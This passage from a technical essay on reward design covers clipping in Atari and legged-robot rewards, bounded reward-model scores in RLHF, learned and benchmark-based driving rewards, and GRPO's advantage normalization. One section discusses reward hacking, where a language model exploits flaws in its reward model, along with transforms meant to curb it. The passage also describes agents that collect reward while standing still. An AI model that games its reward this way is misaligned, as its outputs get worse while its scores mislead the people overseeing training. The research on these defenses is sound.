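The data the designer fits the value to also matter. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth in LESS automatically by fitting it to the density of sampled trajectories, not to anyone's choices. The result describes how those trajectories are spread out, which may not match which routes people consider alike. Their published formula also includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, so a program has to leave out that term or set a minimum bandwidth. Tucker and colleagues let users try out settings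 on a simulated person, but users must first supply that person's true reward function.

A single length scale fitted to several people's pooled answers is a compromise that may suit none of them. One passenger may hardly notice a change from 25 to 27 m/s, while another finds it frightening. With more passengers, the fitted scale will mostly reflect whichever type of passenger is more common in the data. Engineers could also fit the width of a tracking curve by asking people which of two imperfect walks they prefer. They would still have to decide whom to ask, since a nurse who works beside a robot that stops and starts may judge it differently from a manager who only sees when it arrives.

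## Clipping and saturation: where differences stop counting

The tracking curves in the previous section are almost flat far from their target, so all large errors earn about the same reward. Clipping makes a curve exactly flat by replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. A designer can clip a feature before weighting it, a reward before adding it to later rewards, or a total after summing several terms. Driving scores often contain such caps, as do the checklist totals that some developers use to train language models.

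Beyond the limit, the slope of the response curve is zero, so the exchange rate is zero too. Suppose the highway car has weights of 0.2 on speed and −0.5 on jerk, and its designer caps jerk at 3 m/s³. Without the cap, the car would need to go 17.5 m/s faster to make up for an increase in jerk from 3 to 10 m/s³, but with the cap, any gain in speed is enough.

Clipping a total removes every tradeoff among features within the clipped range. If the designer replaces negative totals with zero, a trajectory that scores −1 and one that scores −50 become equal, even if the second is worse in every respect. Improving a single feature then adds no reward until the unclipped total rises above zero.

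More data cannot restore differences that clipping removes. Suppose passengers compare two equally fast rides with jerks of 4 and 10 m/s³, and 95% of them choose the smoother one. With jerk capped at 3, both rides get the same score, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 50% will choose each, whatever the weights are.

### Limits on the size of an update

"Clipping" can also refer to training techniques meant to prevent large policy updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm for robots and language models, improves a policy in rounds. Within a round, raising the probability of a good action by more than a set fraction, often 20%, doesn't improve the training objective any further. The next round starts from the new probability, so an action can go from 10% to 12%, then to 14.4%, and so on. Gradient clipping shortens update steps that are longer than a set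 limit. Both techniques can affect which policy training reaches in practice, but they don't change how much reward any behavior earns.

Clipping the reward is easy to confuse in code with clipping other values. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* lists a PPO clipping limit of 0.2, a maximum gradient length of 1, and limits of 100 on the robot's observations and actions. The one option that clips the reward is called "only_positive_rewards."

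### Atari games

Reward clipping became common through DQN, a 2015 system by Mnih and colleagues that learned to play dozens of Atari games with one set of training parameters. Scores differ so much between games that a step size suited to one would fail in another, so DQN limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where no reward falls outside the range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, and clipping reduces it to 1, the same as a pellet, so the system learns to score often, regardless of how many points it earns each time.

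van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It rescales the network's predictions of future reward and leaves the rewards themselves unchanged. The network outputs a normalized value g, and its prediction is σ·g + μ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the values it is trying to predict. Whenever μ and σ change, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction stays the same. Unlike running z-scores for separate features, this uses one divisor for everything, so a ghost remains worth as many pellets as in the game.

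Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The median difference was close to zero, but scores in some games changed a lot. They rose dramatically in Centipede and Gopher, went from below half of human performance to near it in Frostbite, and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with Pop-Art hunted ghosts and scored higher, while the agent trained with clipped rewards pursued ghosts no more than pellets.

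In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more points over a whole game. Both agents discounted the future so steeply that only rewards within a dozen or so seconds mattered, and clipping happened to compensate for this.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, write that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. In Skiing, every step brings a large negative reward. Clipping turns each of these into −1, so the total depends mostly on how many steps the run took. Yet when they compared several scaling methods in the same agent, clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the others. They attribute this to the design of many Atari games, in which collecting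 lots of rewards of any size is a good strategy.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) had already found that clipping beat Pop-Art overall on Atari, though the clipped agent got stuck in poor strategies in some games, including Centipede. The paper also tested two agents on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them. The agent with adaptive methods did much better than the one with the usual Atari heuristics, which include clipping. But rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect, so the result is not evidence against clipping. The gap must have come from the other heuristics or from Pop-Art rescaling small rewards.

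Schaul and colleagues also tested an agent that learns five value estimates from clipped rewards and five from unclipped ones. It chooses which to follow by the unclipped score each is likely to achieve, so clipping doesn't define success. They think access to clipped rewards explains a good part of this agent's advantage.

### Negative totals in legged robots

The total reward for the walking robots in the previous section often has a minimum value. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, which follows the setup of Rudin and colleagues, adds up ten weighted terms and replaces any negative sum with zero. LeggedGym-Ex has a similar setting, "only_positive_rewards", which is on by default.

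Neither gives a reason for the floor, but it is probably there to stop robots from learning to fall. In MushroomRL's code, an episode ends when the robot's trunk hits something. Without the floor, a clumsy robot early in training might earn −0.02 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying upright indefinitely would be worth −0.02/(1 − 0.99) = −2, while falling at once would be worth about zero. With the floor, staying upright can never be worse than falling.

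Clipping negative totals to zero gives many kinds of bad movement the same reward. In MushroomRL's code, perfect tracking of speed and turning earns 1.5 per second, and each thigh or calf that touches something subtracts 1 per second. If the other terms are zero, a robot that tracks perfectly with one contact earns 0.5. With two contacts the total is −0.5 and with eight it is −6.5, but both count as zero. A robot with two contacts also earns no more by walking at the commanded speed than by standing still.

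The floor also limits how much reward the robot can lose from a brief jolt. In a step of 0.02 seconds, the robot can earn at most about 0.03 from tracking, so that is the most it can lose in the step by slamming a leg into the ground, however hard, or by doing anything else short of falling. If it falls, it can still lose up to 3 in discounted future reward, 100 times as much.

A penalty for falling is an alternative. In the clumsy robot example, any penalty above 2 would make staying upright the better choice and still preserve every difference between totals. LeggedGym-Ex has a setting for this penalty, which is zero by default.

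### Bounded reward-model scores

When engineers train a language model against a reward model, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. One defense is to pass the score r through a curve that flattens at the top. The curves below use the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1.

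Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. They prove that, when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty), the reward that aims at good answers is

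u = log σ(r − r_ref).

u rises one for one with the score when the score is far below the reference, but barely rises when the score is far above it. For example, one answer might beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a penalty strength of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10, while training on u multiplies them by 1.01.

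If the engineer adds a transformed helpfulness score to a transformed harmlessness score, the sum gives more weight to whichever is weaker relative to its reference. A small increase in either original score raises the sum in proportion to the probability that the answer fails to beat the reference on that property. For an answer that beats the reference on helpfulness 45% of the time and on harmlessness 99% of the time, a small gain in helpfulness counts 0.55/0.01 = 55 times as much as an equal gain in harmlessness. A sum of the original scores would count them equally. The choice of reference therefore affects how the two properties are weighted. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness only, so once an answer is clearly safer than a refusal, further gains in harmlessness add little to the sum.

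In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, models trained on transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every distance from the original model, according to two evaluators. They also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional. The reference score has to vary with the prompt, because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point. With a fixed reference of zero, the transform made results worse.

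*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference answers. This reward is bounded above and below, so the difference between a bad answer and a far worse one also nearly vanishes. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 0.01% to 1% adds about 0.01 to this reward, but 4.6 to the logarithmic one.

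The researchers trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and had another language model compare its answers with those of the model before this training. The table gives win rates, adjusted for length, after one pass through the data.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Running z-score | 0.03% |
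| Log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Running min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of Fu and colleagues | 70.8% |

Plain clipping may have failed because its limits rise along with the scores. A fixed ceiling did help in a separate test. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape, because squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty alone reduced reward hacking. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models at equal distances from the original model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is that stopping a little late does less damage.

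Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics, where an extra unit of a good matters less to someone who already has plenty. Below a threshold τ, the reward is β(r − τ). Above it, the reward is

((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

which becomes ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1. They applied it to harmlessness with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, and added the raw helpfulness score. One unit of harmlessness is then worth two units of helpfulness below the threshold, but only a quarter of a unit once harmlessness reaches 3.

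The table compares what one more unit of score is worth under each curve. The hard cap has its limit at the reference.

| Curve | 5 below the reference or threshold | 5 above it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Utility-inspired, with β = 2 and γ = 1 | 2 | 0.17 |

Excluding ties, an automated judge found the model trained with the utility-inspired curve less harmful than one trained on the plain sum 75% of the time, and more helpful 52% of the time. This is weak evidence for the curve, because variation between training runs could explain the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also report a run that transformed helpfulness with β = 1, γ = 0 and τ = −3. These settings reduce the formula to r + 3, which adds the same constant to every answer's reward and leaves the objective unchanged, yet that run had the same win rates of 75%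 and 52%. With τ = −5, which also only adds a constant, the harmlessness win rate was 47%.

### When a limit is worth its cost

The best argument for a ceiling is that differences between high scores are mostly error, so ignoring them does little harm. The reward model that Fu and colleagues used matched the recorded preferences on only about 70% of test pairs, so it probably can't distinguish an excellent answer from a slightly better one. When they lowered the ceiling, the reward model's scores fell but the win rate rose.

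The ceiling still has to be high enough to preserve important differences in quality. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a hard cap reduces reward hacking but also gives clearly better answers the same reward as acceptable ones, and sometimes does worse than no cap. A curve that flattens gradually still gives the better answer a slightly higher reward.

Some measurements need limits on both sides. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes training a model to follow instructions that a program can check, with a bonus for answers whose likelihood under a reference model falls within a set range. The original model scored 3.98 for quality. The trained model scored 4.01 with both limits, 3.51 without the upper limit and 2.16 without the lower one. However, it satisfied only 29% of the constraints with both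 limits, compared with 43% without the lower one.

Clipping shrinks a large penalty whether it comes from a faulty measurement or a real disaster. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that this repeatedly made the performance of an agent with Pop-Art collapse. Clipping would reduce the penalty to −1, which is sensible if the reset is just a quirk of the display. But if the displayed score is what matters, the best strategy is to stop scoring just before the reset, and an agent trained on clipped rewards has almost no reason to learn that.

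A floor under bad outcomes therefore needs a stronger justification than a ceiling on good ones. A low ceiling forgoes some improvement, but once an outcome reaches a floor that is set too high, further harm brings no added penalty. The floor is easier to defend if another rule covers the worst cases, as ending the episode does for falls, or if the people affected don't mind the differences it removes. A designer worried about faulty jerk readings can set the cap above any jolt the car could physically produce, which limits the effect of sensor errors and preserves the difference in reward between an uncomfortable ride and an injury.

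## Driving: the choices inside learned and benchmark-based rewards

Driving researchers now get reward functions in two main ways. Some infer the weights from recorded driving, as Huang and colleagues do in their highway model. Others train a planner, the program that decides where the car goes next, on the score a public benchmark uses to rank planners. Both kinds of reward contain divisors, curves and limits, and anyone can work out their effects from the published formulas.

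### A reward fitted to highway drivers

Huang and colleagues measure the risk from the car in front as exp(−h), where h is the headway in seconds, or the gap to that car divided by the driver's own speed. The slope of the curve is −exp(−h), so shortening the headway slightly at 1 second adds e (about 2.7) times as much risk as shortening it by the same amount at 2 seconds. The learned weight multiplies both amounts equally, so this ratio is the same for every driver in the study, cautious or reckless.

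The ratio comes from measuring headway in seconds and putting it unscaled into the exponential, which gives the curve a width of 1 second. With exp(−h/2), the ratio would be 1.6. Headway also leaves out whether the gap is closing. If the following car is moving at 30 m/s, its headway to a car 30 meters ahead is 1 second whether the car ahead is pulling away or braking hard. The model adds up the risk over five seconds, which captures some of the difference.

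The collision feature is a trajectory's number of time steps in collision, divided by the largest such number in the dataset. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the fixed weight of −10 makes a trajectory with the largest number about 1/22,000 (e⁻¹⁰) as likely as an otherwise equal trajectory without collisions. A trajectory with half that number is about 1/150 (e⁻⁵) as likely.

Huang and colleagues don't report how much fixing this weight improved accuracy, but the L2 penalty may explain the improvement, because the penalty keeps a learned crash weight small when nobody crashes. If each of a driver's 35 training scenes offered 30 trajectories that were equally good except that one was a full collision, the learned weight would settle at about −3. The model would then assign the crash one-twentieth the probability of each alternative, which is far too high for a real driver.

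The other weights come from data, and the researchers read them as preferences. They write that speed weighs more than ride comfort for one driver who overtakes on the right. Since they divide each feature by its maximum, these weights compare the highest speed total in the dataset with the highest acceleration totals. Some of those maxima may come from trajectories that nobody drove. The recorded drivers presumably did not crash, so the collision maximum must come from the candidate trajectories the researchers generated, with target speeds up to 5 m/s above or below the current one. If the other maxima also come from these candidates, a wider range of candidates would change the learned weights.

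One feature represents other people's interests by adding up the braking that the car's maneuver forces on the vehicles behind it, as predicted by a standard car-following model. Without this feature, the average error in the predicted final position rose from 2.07 to 2.20 meters when each driver had personal weights, and from 2.68 to 3.41 meters when all drivers shared one set. An engineer with personalized rewards might drop the feature to save computation, since it improves predictions by only 13 centimeters. The reward would then hardly penalize making other people brake. Prediction error measures how well a reward matches the driver's choices, so it is a poor test of a feature that protects other people.

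### A reward fitted to pairs of drivers

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) fitted a reward for two small single-seat electric vehicles whose passengers want to talk as they ride. Ten pairs of people drove the vehicles around an office corridor for 409 minutes in total. The reward penalizes deviations from preferred values, such as a preferred distance between the vehicles. It divides each deviation by a scale meant to give a weight of 1 the same influence for every deviation, then applies a weight learned by maximum-entropy IRL.

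The researchers report how well different weights explain the drivers' choices among the trajectories the planner could generate.

| Weights | Average log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | −3.346 | 3.5% |
| Equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| None (chance) | −4.774 | 0.8% |

Equal weights achieve 69% of the fitted weights' improvement over chance, so the differences between the fitted weights contributed at most 31%. Their contribution could be smaller, because the score for equal weights depends on their common value, which Morales and Ferreri do not state, and a better value would raise that score. If the weights are all close to zero, the model predicts chance, and if they are all very large, it predicts that drivers almost never deviate from the best option. At least 69% of the improvement came from the choice of features, preferred values and scales,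 together with the overall size of the weights.

Even so, the two sets of weights can imply different tradeoffs. The published weights penalize being 1 centimeter off the preferred position in the lane as much as being 4.4 centimeters off the preferred distance from the other vehicle. With equal weights, the equivalent error in distance is 1.5 centimeters.

The researchers changed several weights after fitting them, because a fit to single moments cannot detect problems that build up over a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The paper lists one weight for each of the eight terms but does not mark which ones changed. The four round numbers (2, 3, 3 and 6) may be the adjusted ones. The score of −3.346 therefore applies to a somewhat different reward from the one the planner uses.

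Two further choices limit which preferences the reward can represent, whatever its weights. The human pairs alternated between riding close together on a diagonal, about 0.65 meters apart sideways, and riding abreast at about 1.41 meters. The reward has a single preferred distance, so the planner keeps the vehicles about 1.16 meters apart, between the two. Morales and Ferreri accept this because the planner's formation suits conversation. In simulated runs along a clear corridor, the vehicles were in a good position for talking 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 53% to 56% for the human drivers.

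The planner also gives the two passengers' utilities equal weight, and the researchers set those weights by hand. They recruited pairs of equal seniority to keep status from affecting the distances, so their data could hardly show how people weigh a superior's comfort against a subordinate's.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

A benchmark score combines safety, progress and comfort into one number, so researchers can use it to train a planner without demonstrations. The best-known scores multiply a few checks, most of which are pass-or-fail, by a weighted average of other terms. nuPlan is a simulator built from recorded traffic. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on the same kind of data, scores a four-second plan with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) or its extended version (EPDMS).

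| Score | Terms that multiply | Terms in the average, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | At-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction, minimum progress | Progress 5, time to collision 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
| PDMS | At-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area | Progress 5, time to collision 5, comfort 2 |
| EPDMS | The same two, driving direction, traffic lights | Progress 5, time to collision 5, lane keeping 2, smooth motion 2, consistency between successive plans 2 |

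NAVSIM scores a plan's progress by dividing the distance it covers along the route by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, would cover safely. The ratio is capped at 1, so a plan that goes further earns nothing extra, while a more cautious one loses points. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a progress score of 100 for PDM-Closed on one test set and 87.4 for recorded human drivers on another. Full marks therefore require matching the pace of one particular program, and typical human driving falls short of it.

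Multiplication gives any plan that hits a pedestrian a score of zero, however much progress it makes. A planner can still trade safety for progress, because it cannot be certain what will happen and is trained to maximize its expected score. Suppose a slow plan is certain to be safe and gets full marks on everything except progress, where it gets 0.6. Under EPDMS it scores (5 × 0.6 + 11)/16 = 0.875. A faster plan gets full marks on everything, including progress, unless it crashes and scores zero. The faster plan has the higher expected score as long as its chance of crashing is below 12.5%. Under PDMS, where progress makes up more of the average, the limit is 16.7%.

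The score can favor a one-in-ten chance of a crash to arrive a little sooner, a trade no careful driver would accept, because a crash can lower the score by at most 1 and the other terms account for a large share of that. The product also gives all complete failures the same score. A plan that strays slightly off the road and one that runs someone over both get zero, as with the clipped totals in legged robots.

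Li and colleagues use EPDMS to train a planner that works from camera images. The planner chooses among 16,384 trajectories, and in each training scene it learns from the scores of all of them. The researchers created the trajectories by clustering recorded driving, so human data still determine the options, though not their rewards. They then trained versions whose reward included only some of the score's terms.

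| Terms in the reward | EPDMS | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Consistency between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 72.0 | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 |

The total was bound to improve, because EPDMS counts progress and comfort and the last two versions were trained on more of what it counts. The collision score, which is more informative, fell by 0.8 points, equivalent to about 100 more collisions in the roughly 12,000 test scenes. This is not strong evidence that the full reward makes the car less safe, because other safety measures held steady or improved slightly and each version is a single training run. But the ranking of the three planners depends on the benchmark's weights, since someone who cared only about at-fault collisions would pick the planner with the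 lowest total.

The final version also departs from the benchmark's weights. Li and colleagues subtract an extra 0.2 from the reward when a plan changes too abruptly from the previous one. Compared with training on the benchmark's own score (EPDMS) alone, adding this penalty raised consistency from 53.8 to 77.2 and lowered progress from 89.3 to 84.1. The total benchmark score rose from 84.2 to 85.3.

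Weights can also determine which planner scores highest on a benchmark. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a planner scores zero for a scenario unless it reaches its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road. If it succeeds, its score is a weighted average of comfort (0.2), alignment with the lane (0.5) and closeness to the lane's center (0.3). In randomly chosen scenarios with standard simulated traffic, the paper's own planner beats PDM-Closed by 70 to 64. It reaches the goal in 92.5% of scenarios, compared with 67.7% for PDM-Closed, but its comfort score is 38, compared with 89. The paper's averages imply that if the weights on comfort and alignment were swapped, PDM-Closed would win by about 62 to 56.

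### Route completion instead of a sum

Many planners trained by reinforcement learning use a sum of separate rewards, for example for matching a target speed, position and direction. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a popular reward of this kind, from a planner called Roach, can go wrong. At a red light, the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Some cars learned to wait at green lights too, because the light would soon turn red again and waiting carried no risk of a crash. Most later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light.

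Jaeger and colleagues replace the sum with one main quantity. At each time step, the reward is

(percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T.

The factors lie between 0 and 1 and penalize minor faults. For instance, driving in the opposite lane sets the reward for the step to zero. Speeding reduces it gradually, to zero at 8 km/h over the limit. A major fault, such as a collision or running a red light, ends the episode, and T is 1 for these two. The route is worth 100 points in total, so a car cannot collect rewards indefinitely by standing still.

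This reward has fewer weights to tune, but it still implies exchange rates. The training routes are 1 kilometer long, so 10 meters are worth one point. At ten steps per second, a car driving at 10 m/s earns 0.1 points per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step, its future progress is worth about 10 points. A car that collides early in the route therefore loses 11 points, 10 for lost progress and 1 for T. A near miss, where a simple forecast predicts a collision within a second, halves the reward for the next 500 steps. The car then loses about 5 points, almost half as much as for a collision. If it collides ten meters before the destination, it loses only about 2 points, although the collision may do just as much harm.

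Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, where a simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. A car that had finished earned no further reward for avoiding a crash, and the planners drove aggressively to make quick progress. They added a constant bonus for every step without a major fault, set so that 60 of the 100 available points come from the bonus and 40 from the original reward.

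Comfort limits also differ between simulators. In nuPlan, they come from human driving, and braking harder than about 4 m/s² counts as uncomfortable. In CARLA, the simulator used for the other experiments, the limit is 20 m/s², roughly twice the hardest braking that ordinary tires allow. Jaeger and colleagues explain that CARLA has no human reference values and that they chose wide limits so that the car could comply. They acknowledge that the result might not be comfortable in a real car. A reader who knew only that the reward includes a comfort term would not know how loose its limits are.

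They compared the two rewards in CARLA, with five training runs for each reward. The numbers are driving scores out of 100, with standard deviations across the runs.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 (7) | 2 (2) |
| Route completion | 21 (11) | 38 (3) |

With small updates, the sum did better because it gives more detailed guidance at each step. With larger updates, most cars trained on the sum got stuck on many routes, collecting rewards for position and direction while standing still. Larger updates matter because they let engineers spread training over many simulators, and with 300 million samples the route-completion planner reached 64.

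The test somewhat favors the route-completion reward, because CARLA's driving score is itself route completion multiplied by penalties. On nuPlan, whose score contains a weighted average, Jaeger and colleagues got their best results by adding time to collision, comfort and speed to progress in the same proportions as the benchmark. The score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1, although this version also trained on twice as many samples. They do not recommend the additive version in general, because in CARLA it again led to cars that stood still. A car in nuPlan starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording, which makes this failure easier to avoid. The comparison is good evidence about which rewards an algorithm can optimize, but it does not settle how heavily a near miss should count against progress.

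### Training on a range of weights

Designers can also postpone the choice of weights. GigaFlow, a large-scale training system from 2025, draws new reward weights at random for each simulated car and gives them to the network as an input. One network learns many driving styles, and an engineer selects a style after training by setting the weights. According to Jaeger and colleagues, GigaFlow needed about a trillion samples to reach a nuPlan score similar to what their planner achieved with a billion, but its simulator was faster, so the two used similar amounts of compute.

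Distelzweig and colleagues use the same method to create simulated traffic with varied driving styles. Each car is assigned ten numbers drawn from uniform ranges, including a collision weight between 0 and 3, a comfort weight between 0 and 0.033, and a speed limit between 5 and 50 m/s. They note that the designer's effort shifts to choosing the distribution of the weights. An engineer can set the collision weight to 30 after training, but the network was trained only on weights up to 3.

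They also tested how much each number matters by changing one at a time in their "normal" driving style and running the network on 1,000 highly interactive scenarios.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Collision weight from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.9% of scenarios |
| Comfort weight from 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations rise from 0.62 to 5.12 per scenario |
| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | Average speed falls from 8.95 to 6.72 m/s |
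| Lane-alignment weight from 0.013 to 0.00025 | Share of time out of line with the lane stays at about 10% |

Cutting the collision weight tenfold had little effect. With 1,000 scenarios, the difference between 3.7% and 4.9% could be chance. The penalty for a collision fell by less than the weight did, because it also includes 0.1 for each m/s of speed. At 9 m/s, the penalty fell from 3.9 to 1.2, a factor of about three. A car that crashes also loses the chance to reach its goal, which deters crashes even with a weight of zero.

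The lane-alignment weight had no clear effect, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to the other reward terms already keeping cars in line. The term's small size may also be a reason. For a car heading roughly the right way, the formula multiplies the weight by 0.1 and then by at most 0.0025, so even at its original weight the term adds no more than about three millionths of a point per step. A single comfort violation subtracts 0.015, more than 4,000 times as much. The comfort weight is itself tiny compared with the collision weight, yet removing it multiplied violations by eight, because a car can brake or turn too sharply at every step but gets into a possible collision only occasionally.

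Changing one number can also affect other behavior. Halving the speed limit raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 4.83 per scenario, presumably because the car braked more often to stay below the limit. Removing the comfort penalty raised average speed by 0.84 m/s. An engineer who wants a gentler ride at the same speed would therefore have to adjust several numbers together and measure the result.

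## Language models: combining several rewards into one training signal

A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning usually wants several things from an answer, such as correctness, a required format and a limited length. Each gets a score and a weight. But the most common training algorithm then rescales the scores for every prompt, so the tradeoff the model learns can differ from the one the developer set with those weights.

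### How GRPO computes an advantage

That algorithm is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original paper and often between 4 and 16 in later work. A reward function scores each answer, and the algorithm compares the score with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

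Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. Two further terms limit the size of each update and penalize drift from a reference model. PPO, the older method, needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

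Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If one answer is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

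### Which prompts and answers gain influence

Even with a single reward, GRPO's two divisions favor some data over other data. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The table shows the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages, a rough measure of how strongly a prompt affects the model.

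| Correct answers out of eight | Total push with the division | Total push without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

Questions of medium difficulty have the most influence with or without the division. A very hard or very easy question has 66% as much influence as a medium one with the division, and 44% as much without it.

Dividing by length favors short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. Short correct answers get a larger push per token than long ones, while a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a smaller penalty per token than one of 500. *RL in Name Only* (2025) gives the same explanation and finds that training on incorrect answers contributes significantly to longer outputs.

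Liu, Chen and colleagues propose removing both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped growing longer and reasoning performance did not decline. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective does not include it. They suspect that it comes from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length. If so, many developers have unintentionally rewarded long wrong answers.

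*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO's division by answer length made training unstable for a model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but not for one whose answers varied less. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports training a trillion-parameter model with an objective that counted each token equally. Longer answers therefore got more total credit, and answers kept growing even on simple questions that the model already got right. If the goal is the highest average reward per question, Dr. GRPO has the best claim to neutrality because it follows the gradient of that average. With several rewards, though, the developer still has to decide what the total should contain.

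### Summing first or normalizing first

The simplest way to use several rewards is to apply GRPO to their weighted sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) argues that this loses information. In its example, the model writes two answers to each prompt and can earn 1 point for each of two requirements. Because GRPO normalizes the totals within each group of answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2. The paper's alternative, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results.

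| Total scores of the two answers | Advantages if the rewards are summed first (GRPO) | Advantages if each is normalized first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because the paper divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Under GRPO, an answer that scores higher than the other on both requirements gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on only one, whereas under GDPO it gets twice the advantage. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a batch of prompts by the same factor, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

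In this example, both methods favor the better answer and differ only in how strongly they do so. The paper also describes three answers that each total 1 point, the first two by meeting one requirement and the third by meeting the other. It states that GDPO gives them nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero, as under GRPO.

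The order of operations matters more when it changes which answer training favors. Suppose one of eight answers is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted.

| Answer | Total score | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted (1) | 1 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Wrong, well formatted (4) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
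| Neither (3) | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

GRPO cannot distinguish the first two kinds of answer because it uses only the total reward. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also holds for rewards that vary continuously, such as the accuracy and completeness of an image caption. But the two kinds of answer should tie if the developer really considers correctness and format equally valuable.

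### Effective weights

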